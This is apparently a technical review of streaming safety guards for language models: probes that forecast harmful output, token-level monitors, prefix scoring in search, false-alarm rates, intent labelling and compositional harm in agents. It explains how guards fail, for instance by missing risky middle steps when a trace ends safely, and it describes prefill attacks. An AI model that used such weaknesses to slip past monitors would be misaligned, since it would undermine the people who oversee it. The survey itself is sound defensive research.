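Probes that read the activations at a single token worked poorly. Their AUROC, averaged over all models and types of training data, was 72.0%, compared with 92.5% for probes that keep the highest value so far in each dimension of the processed activations. Single-token scores, which range from 0 to 1, also changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a guard with a fixed threshold would trigger at nearly random moments.

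The training data explains part of why this seems to conflict with the success of the single-token probe in the earlier study. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on each model's own traces and outcomes, as Chan and colleagues did, the single-token probes averaged about 86%. The probes that kept the highest values averaged 96%, and the best language model judging the text averaged 82%.

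Predictions of harm again improved gradually as the probe received more of the trace. For mathematics, predictions of a wrong final answer were nearly as good after 5% of the trace as after all of it. This may be little evidence about early errors, because the mathematics probes were much weaker overall, and most of what they could predict might come from a rough sense of the problem's difficulty, which is available from the start.

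Two further results suggest that the high AUROC values overstate how well the probes can forecast. One set of probes was trained only to recognise harmful text in existing datasets, with no data on how a model's responses turned out, yet still averaged 92% at predicting outcomes. The researchers present this as a way to save training costs, but it also means that recognising harmful material in the prompt and trace is enough for most of the score. When a harmful answer followed a safe-looking trace, the probes detected only about 40% of cases at a 5% false alarm rate.

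*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations just after the first generated token to predict whether the final response will be harmful. Its detector selects the dimensions that best separate harmful from harmless outcomes, groups those that behave alike, and combines the groups across layers. On five sets of prompts, its F1 ranged from 64 to 79 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 83 for Qwen3-8B. In nearly every comparison, it beat guard models that were given the first ten tokens of text.

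The results for Qwen3-8B are based on very few harmful responses. On one prompt set, the reported accuracy of 98.94% and F1 of 83.06 match what a detector would get if it found the only harmful response among 94 and wrongly flagged one harmless response. On another, the figures fit a detector that found one of three harmful responses among 103. The F1 there is 74.5 because it averages the score for harmful responses with the much higher score for harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B produced a more even mix of harmful and harmless responses, so its results are more informative.

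The detector also transferred poorly. When it was trained on one prompt set and tested on the other four, its average F1 for Llama-3.1-8B was between 42 and 59. Wang, Wei and colleagues kept only responses on which three judge models agreed, so the tests leave out borderline cases. The detector was still more accurate after the first token than just before it, so the start of a response adds some predictive information to the prompt, although one token is a weak basis for stopping a response.

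### The Streaming Content Monitor

*From Judgment to Interference* makes the most impressive claim about early stopping. It introduces FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word, and the Streaming Content Monitor, a guard trained on that dataset.

To label the words, the researchers first had a language model mark each sentence of a response as harmful or harmless. They kept a response only if these marks fitted its overall label. In the harmful sentences, they then labelled content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and all other words as harmless. They chose this rule after inspecting two alternatives by hand, one of which was to ask a language model to make a response harmless by deleting words.

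The rule is crude. In "here are some steps to hack into someone's private email", it labels "email" as harmful, just like "hack". It also labels "steps" as harmful, although nothing harmful has appeared when the model writes that word. The labels therefore mostly track whether a word belongs to a harmful sentence, and they depend slightly on words that come later.

The training objective has three parts:

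$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

$L_{\text{tok}}$ compares each token's score with its word label. $L_{\text{hol}}$ compares a score for the whole response, computed at the last token, with the response's label. The third part links them:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\, c_{\max})$$

where $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the whole-response score and $c_{\max}$ the highest token score. If the response scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, this loss is 1.27. If some token also scores 0.9, it falls to 0.09. In the reverse case, where a token scores 0.9 but the response only 0.1, the loss is just 0.01. The formula therefore pushes the monitor to find a harmful token in a harmful response but hardly discourages false alarms in a harmless one. That task falls to $L_{\text{tok}}$.

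In use, the system drops the whole-response scorer and counts the tokens whose score reaches a threshold. The largest version stops the response at the fourth token that scores at least 0.7, whether or not the four are adjacent.

The researchers compared the monitor with classifiers trained on complete responses. The table gives macro F1 over the harmful and harmless labels.

| Base model | Classifier on complete responses | Same classifier on prefixes | Monitor |
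|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

Training on complete responses does not fully determine how a model judges prefixes, as the drop in the middle column shows. The monitor avoids this drop and stops harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% of tokens.

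The 18% figure shows that the monitor reacts quickly, but it can't show that the monitor predicts harm before it appears. Harmful words are spread almost evenly through the harmful responses in FineHarm, and 46% of the sentences in most of these responses are harmful, so a monitor that only detects harm already present would also stop early on this dataset.

### How much comes from the prompt

FineHarm has another feature that makes the task easier. Of its 12,837 harmful responses, 12,677 came from harmful prompts. Only 6,091 of its 16,245 harmless responses did. A guard could therefore ignore the response, flag everything that follows a harmful prompt, and catch 99% of the harmful responses with a precision of 68%. This rule makes almost the same errors as the 7B classifier on prefixes:

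| | Precision, harmful | Recall, harmful | Precision, harmless | Recall, harmless | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag by prompt alone | 67.5 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 62.5 | 78.3 |
| 7B classifier on prefixes | 67.9 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 63.2 | 78.6 |

The first row uses the whole dataset and the second uses only the test portion, which should have a similar mix. The close match between the rows suggests that the classifier mostly judged the prompt when it had little of the response.

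No rule based only on whether the prompt is harmful could reach 97.5, so the monitor must also be separating harmful from harmless responses to harmful prompts. This may be easy in FineHarm. Harmless responses to harmful prompts average 163 words and harmful ones 416, which suggests that many of the harmless ones are short refusals. A refusal can usually be recognized from its first sentence, and 18% of 416 words is about 75 words, which is usually more than one sentence.

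A monitor could also score well partly by recognising one model's writing style. Before filtering, about 41% of the harmful responses came from a single uncensored model that the researchers ran themselves, while the harmless responses all came from an existing dataset.

Lenin and colleagues encountered the same problem while correcting their guard, which had mostly been scoring the prompt. In an early attempt, they trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, but the two responses came from different models. Accuracy on such pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, while the average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of this gap to the guard learning to recognize which model wrote each response.

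For the final version, one model wrote both responses in each pair, and about half of the unsafe responses began with a safe passage. Lenin and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the guard on this data and averaged its weights with the original's. Average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The gains were largest on the two benchmarks made up mostly of safe responses to harmful-sounding prompts, which fits the explanation that the original guard had been judging the prompt. However, Lenin and colleagues designed the corrective data around errors on the same six benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks.

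An earlier experiment shows why the unsafe half of each pair matters. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts, the guard's false alarm rate halved, but its recall fell by 17 points because it had begun classifying whole topics as safe.

Tests of timing can miss the same weakness. The streaming test that Kavumba and colleagues use contains only unsafe responses, and in 91% of them the harm is in the first sentence. A guard that recognised the harmful prompts and stopped each response at the first token would look perfectly timed. Their guard's high share of timely stops is therefore weak evidence that it could predict a harmful turn later in a response.

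Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their probe could not succeed just by telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It could still learn which harmful requests the model tends to refuse. With none of the trace, the probe reached an F1 of about 50, compared with 27 for random guesses and 43 for always predicting "safe", which shows roughly how much that knowledge helps. The rise to between 75 and 80 comes from the reasoning.

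A forecast of harm can legitimately use the prompt, because the prompt is part of the prefix. If a model complies with 90% of harmful requests of some kind, a high forecast is correct even before the first word of the response. But a prompt filter could make the same forecast without scoring any steps, so a step-level reward model is worth using only if it can distinguish harmful from harmless responses to the same prompt. If a score is supposed to measure harm already present, basing it on the prompt is a mistake.

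### Searching with scores for unfinished responses

Guided search depends heavily on telling apart responses to the same prompt, because all its branches share that prompt. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested guided search as a defence against an attack that supplies the first ten tokens of a harmful response and lets the model continue. Llama 3 8B wrote the continuations, and a small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored them. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests when every defence used the same amount of computation.

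| Method | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Sample whole responses, keep the safest | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Monte Carlo tree search and beam search, two standard forms of guided search, did worse than sampling whole responses and scoring each one once. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation scoring takes. A search that considers ten possible next tokens has to run the guard ten times, using computation that could instead go toward sampling more responses.

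Inaccurate scores for prefixes could produce the same pattern. Llama Guard is designed to judge responses, and its errors on short fragments could make a search drop the wrong branches. A comparison with the same number of candidates, ignoring the compute used for scoring, would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not isolate them.

SAFFRON-1 offers some indirect evidence. It replaces the guard with a model that estimates the scores of all possible next tokens in one run. This model was trained to imitate Llama Guard's scores on about four million prefixes. A search using the imitated scores beat whole-response sampling, which would have been unlikely if Llama Guard's scores on prefixes were useless. This favours the compute explanation, although the imitating model may also have smoothed out some of the guard's errors, and the search procedure differed in other ways.

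Other results leave room for doubt. When beam search used four extensions per branch instead of two, the success rate of attacks fell from 78% to 56%, but the computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. With whole-response sampling, the success rate was about 40%, using 190 trillion operations. These percentages probably come from only 32 requests. The responses were also at most 32 tokens long, so most were fragments. The experiment compares scoring a fragment once with scoring it at every step, and doesn't show how the methods would compare on long answers or reasoning traces.

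### False alarms over many steps

A guard that checks every step gets many chances to be wrong. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual rule for evaluating streaming guards, which counts a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless step with probability $p$, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

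$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The traces in *HarmThoughts* average about 56 sentences. A guard with a false alarm rate of 1% per sentence would wrongly stop 43% of harmless traces of that length. It would wrongly stop 91% of harmless traces of about 239 sentences, the length that s1.1-7B wrote with a limit of 4,000 tokens. To wrongly stop only 1% of harmless 56-sentence traces, the guard would need a false alarm rate of about 0.018% per sentence, or one in 5,600.

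In practice, a guard's errors are correlated, because a guard that is oversensitive to a topic tends to flag many steps of the same trace. In the extreme case, all the errors could fall in 5% of traces, where the guard flags each step with probability 20%. The average false-flag rate per step is still 1%, but the guard stops only 5% of harmless traces, including almost every response on that topic.

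Many guards reduce false alarms by requiring two flags in a row. How much this helps also depends on how correlated false flags are across steps. The table gives the share of harmless 56-step traces that a guard would stop, again with an average false-flag rate of 1% per step.

| | Stop at one flag | Stop at two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 43% | 0.5% |
| After a false flag, the next step is flagged half the time | 25% | 13% |

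When a guard's errors are correlated, acting on a single flag causes fewer false alarms in total than if the errors were independent, but a second flag is much less useful as a check. This matters most for guards that score every token, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. *SentGuard* avoids some of the problem by deciding once per sentence, arguing that token-level decisions are unstable.

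The Streaming Content Monitor counts flagged tokens over the whole response, so a longer response is more likely to reach the threshold of four flags even if it is harmless. If each harmless token had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless 100-token response would reach four flags about 2% of the time and a 400-token one about 57% of the time. On FineHarm, raising the threshold from one flag to ten increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%.

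False alarm rates for whole responses already include this accumulation. Kavumba and colleagues measured such a rate for their forecasting guard, 4.5%, and the strict 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream had a rate of 4.6% on the same harmless responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* introduces Qwen3Guard-Stream, which classifies the prompt and then each token of the response. Both rates apply to responses of the length tested, and the rate could be much higher for a reasoning trace several times as long.

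Qwen3Guard is slightly less accurate when it judges responses as they appear. On six benchmarks, the 8B streaming version averages an F1 of 80.4, compared with 83.6 for the version that judges complete responses. The forecasting guard reaches 81.9. In the timing test, it also missed 4.9% of responses, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, so training on forecasts brought a modest gain without more false alarms.

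A developer can also set the threshold based on the false alarm rate of the whole system instead of the rate per step. Anthropic did this for its constitutional classifiers, which screen prompts and stop responses while its Claude models write them. According to Kavumba and colleagues, the first version learned to predict the label of the finished response from each prefix, so its score is a forecast. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) chose the thresholds for prompts and responses together, under limits on the total false alarm rate. On 5,000 real conversations, the system refused about 19 more times than the model without it, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

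For the later version, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Their best linear probe, which uses a 16-token window, stopped attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. If each conversation had 56 independent checks, limiting false alarms to 0.1% of conversations would require a false alarm rate of about 0.002% per check.

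These results show that a streaming guard can check each response many times and still rarely raise false alarms in ordinary use. The average false-alarm rate over ordinary conversations can be low even when the rate on a few subjects is high, so Sharma and colleagues also tested their classifiers separately on everyday and scientific questions about chemistry.

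## Unclear intent and reasoning that discusses harm in order to avoid it

Questions about chemistry and medicine attract false alarms partly because people with opposite purposes can ask them in the same words. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is dangerous, and the model starts to reason:

1. The user wants to know what dose of this medicine is dangerous.
2. Taking more than the daily maximum on the leaflet can cause serious harm.
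3. This could be a carer filling a pill box, or someone who is thinking about an overdose.

Step 2 is true and relevant whoever is asking. It helps a carer keep a relative safe, but someone at risk could misuse it. Neither this invented prompt nor the reasoning shows which of them asked.

### Three meanings of "intent"

A harm score that accounts for intent could reflect what the user wants, what the model is about to do, or the role of a sentence in the argument.

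| Meaning of intent | Possibilities for the medicine question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | To prevent an overdose, or to take one | Information about the user |
| What the model is about to do | Give the printed limit and emergency advice, or describe toxic amounts in detail | The next steps |
| What step 2 does in the argument | Supply part of the answer, or explain why the answer should leave some details out | The steps around it |

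A forecast of harm estimates what the model is about to do, and a few more steps often make that clear. Later steps can also reveal a sentence's role, as with the warning in *HarmThoughts* that an activity is illegal. But more reasoning provides no new evidence about the user. If $u$ is the user's purpose, $x$ the prompt and $y_{1:t}$ the steps so far, then

$$P(u \mid x, y_{1:t}) = P(u \mid x)$$

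This holds because the model writes each step using only its own earlier steps and the prompt, which includes any answers the user gives to follow-up questions. The reasoning can still help a scorer interpret the prompt, for example by pointing out that a request for a short story is really a request for working instructions. But if the model writes "the user probably means harm" and the guard treats this as new evidence about the user, the guard counts the evidence in the prompt twice.

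Everyone who sends the same prompt and gets the same reasoning therefore gets the same score. If 3 of every 100 people who ask the medicine question are at risk, training cannot teach a guard to identify them from this text. Someone has to set a policy on which details to withhold from all 100.

### Mentioning harm and assisting it

A step mentions harm when it names a danger, and assists harm when it gives someone real help in causing it. Step 2 only mentions harm. A model has to name a danger to recognise it in its written reasoning, so a scorer that reacts to words about danger will flag reasoning that leads to a refusal as well as reasoning that leads to harmful help.

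This suggests that guard models built for responses would raise too many false alarms on reasoning traces. The best-known test, by Li and colleagues (2025), found a different problem. They collected 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial reasoning models, had three specialists label them, and ran six existing guards on both sets. About half of the answers and traces were unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for three of the guards, first on answers and then on traces.

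| Guard | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 → 23.0 | 34.9 → 18.9 | 44.7 → 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 → 21.4 | 65.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 53.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3 → 3.5 | 43.6 → 37.1 | 57.9 → 52.3 |

All six guards did worse on traces for all three models shown, by 0.2 to 35.2 points. On a balanced set, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67, so these low scores mostly reflect missed harm. For example, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 29.3 on Grok 3's traces, which means that it caught only 17% to 21% of the unsafe ones if at least half of its flags were correct. Li and colleagues (2025) explain that a safe conclusion often leads guards to overlook risky steps in the middle of a trace. Cautious language can therefore make a guard miss harmful assistance, as well as trigger false alarms.

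Part of the loss may come from different definitions of harm. In their main evaluation, Li and colleagues (2025) count a trace as unsafe even if it only hints at a method, such as by saying that building a bomb involves preparing explosive materials. Many readers would consider this only a mention. When GPT-4o followed Li and colleagues' instructions instead of those for Llama Guard 3, its F1 on traces from open models rose from 76.0 to 87.8. But the same change lowered Gemma 3 27B's F1 from 81.6 to 73.7, so changing the instructions this way does not help every model.

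Two further results are more encouraging. Existing guards improved when they read a trace one window at a time, and the best of them reached an F1 of 85.3. This fits the explanation that safe endings mislead them, and a guard that scores unfinished reasoning never sees the ending. The researchers' own guard, which reads the whole trace, reached 92.5. Human reviewers checked its explanations for 80 safe traces and found none that called a harmless passage harmful. With only 80 traces, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%. The safe category also includes ordinary answers to harmless questions, so it is unclear how many of the 80 traces discussed a danger.

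### Rewards for recognising danger

Developers who train models to reason safely must decide how to score a step that names a danger. Two 2026 designs reward steps that recognize danger, but they differ on which steps qualify.

The grading prompt in *SAVeR²* gives half a point for covering every key risk and half for harmless reasoning, which must not analyse specific harmful methods. One language model lists the risks in advance, and another, GPT-4o, grades the trace against the list, with instructions to give the lower score when in doubt.

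Zhou and colleagues reward early recognition. Their judge looks for the first sentence that both recognises the request as harmful and uses this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. Mentioning ethics or danger is not enough. If $k^*$ sentences come before it in a trace of $N$ sentences, the recognition reward is

$$R^{\text{SA}} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

or zero if there is no such sentence. The full reward for a harmful prompt is

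$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} R^{\text{cot}} R^{\text{SA}} + \tfrac{1}{2} R^{\text{ans}}$$

where $R^{\text{cot}}$ and $R^{\text{ans}}$ are a guard model's safety scores for the whole trace and for the answer. Because the recognition reward multiplies the trace score, early recognition earns little if the rest of the trace is dangerous.

Both designs want the model to state the danger explicitly, and both penalise harmful content in the trace. They can still disagree about the same sentence. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, offer a useful comparison, because their judge looks only for substantive help with the harmful request and gives no credit for recognising it. Take again the user who wants to get into an ex-partner's email account, and suppose the whole trace is one of these two sentences:

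| Trace | *SAVeR²* | Zhou and colleagues, recognition reward | Latif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guessing the security questions would open someone else's account, so I won't help." | At most half, because it names a technique | Full | Full or nearly full |
| "Getting into this account would be illegal, invade the owner's privacy and could enable stalking." | Full, if these are the key risks | Zero, because it does not lead to a refusal | Full |

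*SAVeR²* assumes that its two requirements are compatible. This is true for the email request, where the lack of permission is reason enough to refuse. But the requirements conflict when the method is the risk, as when a model has to read code closely to find out whether it steals passwords. A model could also learn to leave such analysis out of the trace while still relying on it.

The early-recognition reward assumes that danger is apparent near the start and that refusing or redirecting is the right response to it. A model that considers and rejects an innocent explanation before refusing gets a lower reward than one that refuses at once. The reward also rises when a model adds text after recognising the danger. A model that recognises it in the third of ten sentences gets 0.8, but adding ten harmless sentences raises the reward to 0.9. Because the judge reads one sentence at a time, the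 reward may be zero when recognition and refusal are in separate sentences, as in "This account belongs to someone else. I won't help."

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that one model can recognise harm more often than another but give fewer safe answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward and tested it on 500 harmful requests. With the recognition reward alone, 71.4% of traces contained a sentence that recognised the danger and acted on it, and 87.4% of answers were safe. With only the safety score for the whole trace, recognition fell to 65.4%, but 97.4% of answers were safe. The full reward gave 72.8% for recognition and 95.4% for safe answers. A step that names the danger is therefore incomplete evidence that the answer will be safe, even when the judge only counts sentences that also reject the request.

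Automated graders can apply either rule fairly consistently, though this does not show which rule is better. In *SAVeR²*, GPT-4o agreed with human scores for the reasoning in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. For 93 of 100 traces, Zhou and colleagues' judge agreed with the human majority about whether any sentence qualified.

Neither reward resolves the medicine question, because both methods sort prompts into harmful and benign before training. If the developers labelled the question harmful, Zhou and colleagues' method would give step 3 no recognition reward, since the step raises the possibility of an overdose without declining to help. If they labelled it benign, the reward would depend only on the answer, and a brief safety note could reduce that reward by a tenth or a fifth for being too cautious. An answer that gives the printed limit and mentions where to find support would suit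 both possible users, but neither label fully rewards the reasoning and the answer together.

*SAVeR²* comes closer with a separate grading prompt for benign requests that look dangerous. The prompt gives partial credit for recognising a well-meant goal, answering the safe part and explaining why the rest is risky. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of benign requests on average across three tests. This rose to 47.7% after safety training without benign examples, and to 22.3% when they were included. Safety training changed several things at once, so the increase in refusals cannot be attributed to the recognition reward alone.

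### What written intents add

A guard could also state the user's intent before giving a verdict. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset called AIMS to test this. The researchers ran three small classifiers on prompts from an existing safety dataset and kept those with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning their wording disguised the request. Six university students read the prompts without seeing any responses. For each prompt they annotated, they wrote one sentence about the user's intent and rated the harm on a four-point scale. The final dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

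After the researchers reduced the ratings to safe or harmful, agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.55. If the two labels were equally common, two annotators would agree on about 78% of prompts. This kappa is lower than the 0.72 to 0.84 for reasoning traces, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose prompts that classifiers were unsure about. It is a reasonable guide to agreement on borderline requests but a poor one for ordinary requests.

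The researchers then trained the same model on the same prompts with three kinds of supervision. Its average F1 on held-out tests was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the new human labels, and 0.822 with both the new labels and the written intents. The new labels seem to have helped despite the disagreement among annotators, perhaps because people recognised disguised harmful prompts that had originally been labelled safe. The annotators changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others.

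Gains of 0.011 are small enough for chance to matter. In another experiment, Ferrao and colleagues trained ten versions of a model on different samples of generated training pairs, and the F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.010 for one method and 0.013 for another. They also compared training with and without intents for twelve pairs of teacher and student models, and report that training with intents did best in nine. But two of the three conditions used intents, so if all three were equally good, one of those two would still come first in about eight of the twelve pairs.

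Better evidence comes from a model that received an extra reward when its stated intent matched the human one. Its average F1 on five outside benchmarks was 0.836 (95% interval 0.824–0.847), compared with 0.818 (0.807–0.830) for a model that also had to state an intent but got no reward for matching. The intervals overlap only slightly, but such intervals usually exclude variation between training runs.

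Even a large gain could not show that the model had learned what users really want, because the annotators did not know either. They were told to identify the information or output the user was trying to obtain, and not to assume motives beyond what the text supported. For the medicine question, a good annotation would be "Get the dangerous dose of a medicine", whoever sent it. An "intent" in AIMS is therefore close to a plain restatement of the request. Restating a request can remove a fictional story or a false excuse, which may explain the gain, but it can't distinguish between two people who ask the same plain question with different intents.

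A correct restatement of the user's intent also does not guarantee a correct label. The reward-trained model avoided several of the earlier model's false alarms even though both models had stated almost the same intent. About 30% of the earlier model's errors remained under all three improved training methods examined, including errors on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. All of the tests classify prompts, so they do not show whether stating the user's intent would help a guard judge a step partway through a reasoning trace.

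### Scoring the help instead of the user

A guard may not need to know the user's intent if its score measures how much help the response gives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues the same for training OpenAI's models. It describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance. An older model, o3, fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 responded to what the wording suggested about the user.

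Their alternative, safe completion, multiplies two scores for the final response:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. For illicit activities, the policy's criterion is whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", so general information can be acceptable even when precise instructions would not be. A refusal can also score well if it gives a reason and offers a useful alternative.

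In a controlled comparison with refusal training, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same overall on benign and malicious prompts, with a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activities. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, compared with 87% after refusal training, and more often judged the safe-completion responses more helpful. The differences between GPT-5 and o3 are larger. Among unsafe responses to biological-risk prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, those two models also differ in much besides their safety training.

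User intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the policy requires refusing even general information that it would otherwise allow. A scorer can apply this rule without guessing at hidden motives because the stated intent is in the prefix. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps more of the older approach. It preserves the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, but makes the refusals more constructive.

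A score based on how much a text would help someone cause harm transfers well to unfinished visible answers. A guard can score the sentences written so far, and the score is the same whether the reader is the carer or the person at risk. Stating the daily maximum adds little to what is printed on the packet, while a detailed account of toxic amounts would add more. The score measures harm already present in the text, and the policy already specifies how to weigh the different people who might read it.

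Private reasoning is harder to judge. Yuan and colleagues use a reward based only on the prompt and the final response, so their results do not show whether the same standard works on a reasoning trace. If harm in discarded reasoning does not count, every step in a deleted trace scores zero. But counting it means that a model will score as harmful when it works out which details are dangerous in order to leave them out, so the score is a poor guide to whether the answer is harmful.

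Early in a trace, there may be no help to score. After step 3 of the medicine example, the trace does not yet include a decision about what to say. A guard that acts at this point has to forecast how much help the model's answer will contain. This is easier than inferring the user's purpose, because developers can sample continuations and check the forecast against them.

However, safe completion may make this forecast harder. When a model is trained to refuse, the first sentence of its answer often shows whether it will refuse. But a model trained to give partial help can begin safe and harmful answers with the same general information, so that they differ only in the details that follow.

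## Steps that are harmless alone and harmful together

In some plans, harm comes only from combining two harmless steps. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a lighting tool for video games, using version R580 of a graphics driver. The agent later plans to install version R590 to train a model on the same machine. Both steps are routine, but the new driver would stop the lighting tool from working.

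### Why separate scores don't add up

Call the two steps A and B. The harm of each on its own is zero, but the harm of the pair is one:

$$H(A) = H(B) = 0, \qquad H(A, B) = 1$$

A context-free scorer rates each step without using the others as input. If it rates A and B correctly on their own, both scores are 0, so their sum is also 0.

A developer might instead give each step 0.5 and flag any trace whose total reaches 1. That works for one pair, but it fails once steps can combine in several ways. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, make this point with parts that are safe in some pairings and unsafe in others. The driver example has the same structure if a second tool needs the newer version:

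| | Agent installs R580 ($b_1$) | Agent installs R590 ($b_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needs R580 ($a_1$) | Works | Breaks |
| Tool needs R590 ($a_2$) | Breaks | Works |

To flag only the harmful pairs at a threshold $T$, the scores $f$ would have to satisfy

$$f(a_1) + f(b_2) \ge T \quad\text{and}\quad f(a_2) + f(b_1) \ge T$$

$$f(a_1) + f(b_1) < T \quad\text{and}\quad f(a_2) + f(b_2) < T$$

The top line implies that the four scores add up to at least $2T$, and the bottom line implies that they add up to less, so no choice of scores can satisfy both. Multiplying positive scores fails for the same reason, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Taking the highest step score also fails, because a step that pushes a harmful pair over the threshold also pushes the harmless pair that contains it over the threshold.

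Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents with tools may together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper estimates that 42.6% of 900 sampled tool-use trajectories contain a step that needs several earlier results at once. Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are harmful.

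In Spera's model, a program that tracks everything the agents have obtained can quickly compute whether they can reach the forbidden result. But the program needs a list of what combines with what, and nobody has such a list for free-form reasoning.

### What a score can show after the first step

If step A is harmful only when step B follows it, a scorer that reads the whole prefix can catch the combination at B, because the prefix includes A. At A, no harm is present yet, so the scorer can only estimate how often B follows.

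Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 traces that reach A continue to B, and that nothing else in them is harmful. The correct forecast after A is then 0.02. A guard that stopped all 1,000 traces at A would prevent 20 harmful outcomes but also cut off 980 harmless traces, while a guard that waited and blocked B would prevent the same 20 without cutting off any harmless traces. If the guard will see B in time and recognise it, a score of 0.02 is therefore no reason to stop at A, however serious the harm would be.

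This is different from missing a harmful step:

| | Score after A | Score after A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast | 0.02 | 1 |
| Scorer that misses the combination | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both scorers give 0.02 after step A, but only the one that still gives 0.02 after step B is wrong. A low score near the beginning of a harmful trace may therefore have been accurate, in which case the error was expecting it to support a decision.

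Scoring each step by how much it changes the forecast attributes nearly all the harm to B, which raises the forecast by 0.98, even though the harm needs both steps. If the agent took the steps in the opposite order, A could get most of the blame instead. This makes the score an arbitrary measure of which step caused the harm, but it is reasonable for a guard, which needs to block the step that completes the combination.

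Formal verification has a similar asymmetry. A safety property there is a rule that something bad never happens. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that a finite prefix is enough to refute such a rule. A clean prefix doesn't prove that the rest will be clean. Franco and Gershenson go further and prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. This is a worst-case result, so a forecast can still be accurate on average over the traces a guard actually sees.

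Some recent guards for agents treat assessing present and future risk as separate tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) gives one score for immediate hazard and another for the risk built up over the prefix. The guard in *JANUS* writes a short prediction of what the agent will do next and uses it to help judge the prefix. Its training labels include a middle category, "potentially unsafe", for prefixes with real risk but no explicit harmful intent.

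Xiong and colleagues also measured how the guard's performance changes with the share of each trajectory it receives. On average, 28.0% of attacks succeeded when it received the first quarter, 17.5% with half, 12.1% with three quarters, and 7.2% with the whole trajectory. Risks from bad planning often became clear only late. In another test, the researchers replaced the guard's prediction with a summary of what actually happened next. Attack success rates on three benchmarks fell from 5.4–8.8% to 4.1–6.3%, so perfect foresight would remove only some of the remaining failures.

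### StepSafe's intervention window

If an early score cannot support a decision, a guard has to learn when there is enough evidence for one. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt so far to label that moment. Its guard, StepSafe, checks each of an agent's actions before it runs, using the task, the access policy, the earlier records and the proposed action. It then lets the agent continue, asks a clarifying question or stops the action.

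For every unsafe trajectory (the sequence of an agent's actions), the training data mark three steps:

- the *signal* $s$, where the risk first becomes visible from the prefix
- the *boundary* $b$, where the action itself would violate the policy
- the *last preventable step* $h$, after which intervening no longer prevents the harm

They always satisfy $s \le b \le h$, and two or all three can coincide. The window for intervening runs from $s$ to $h$. The reward for each decision depends on where in the trajectory the guard makes it:

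| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
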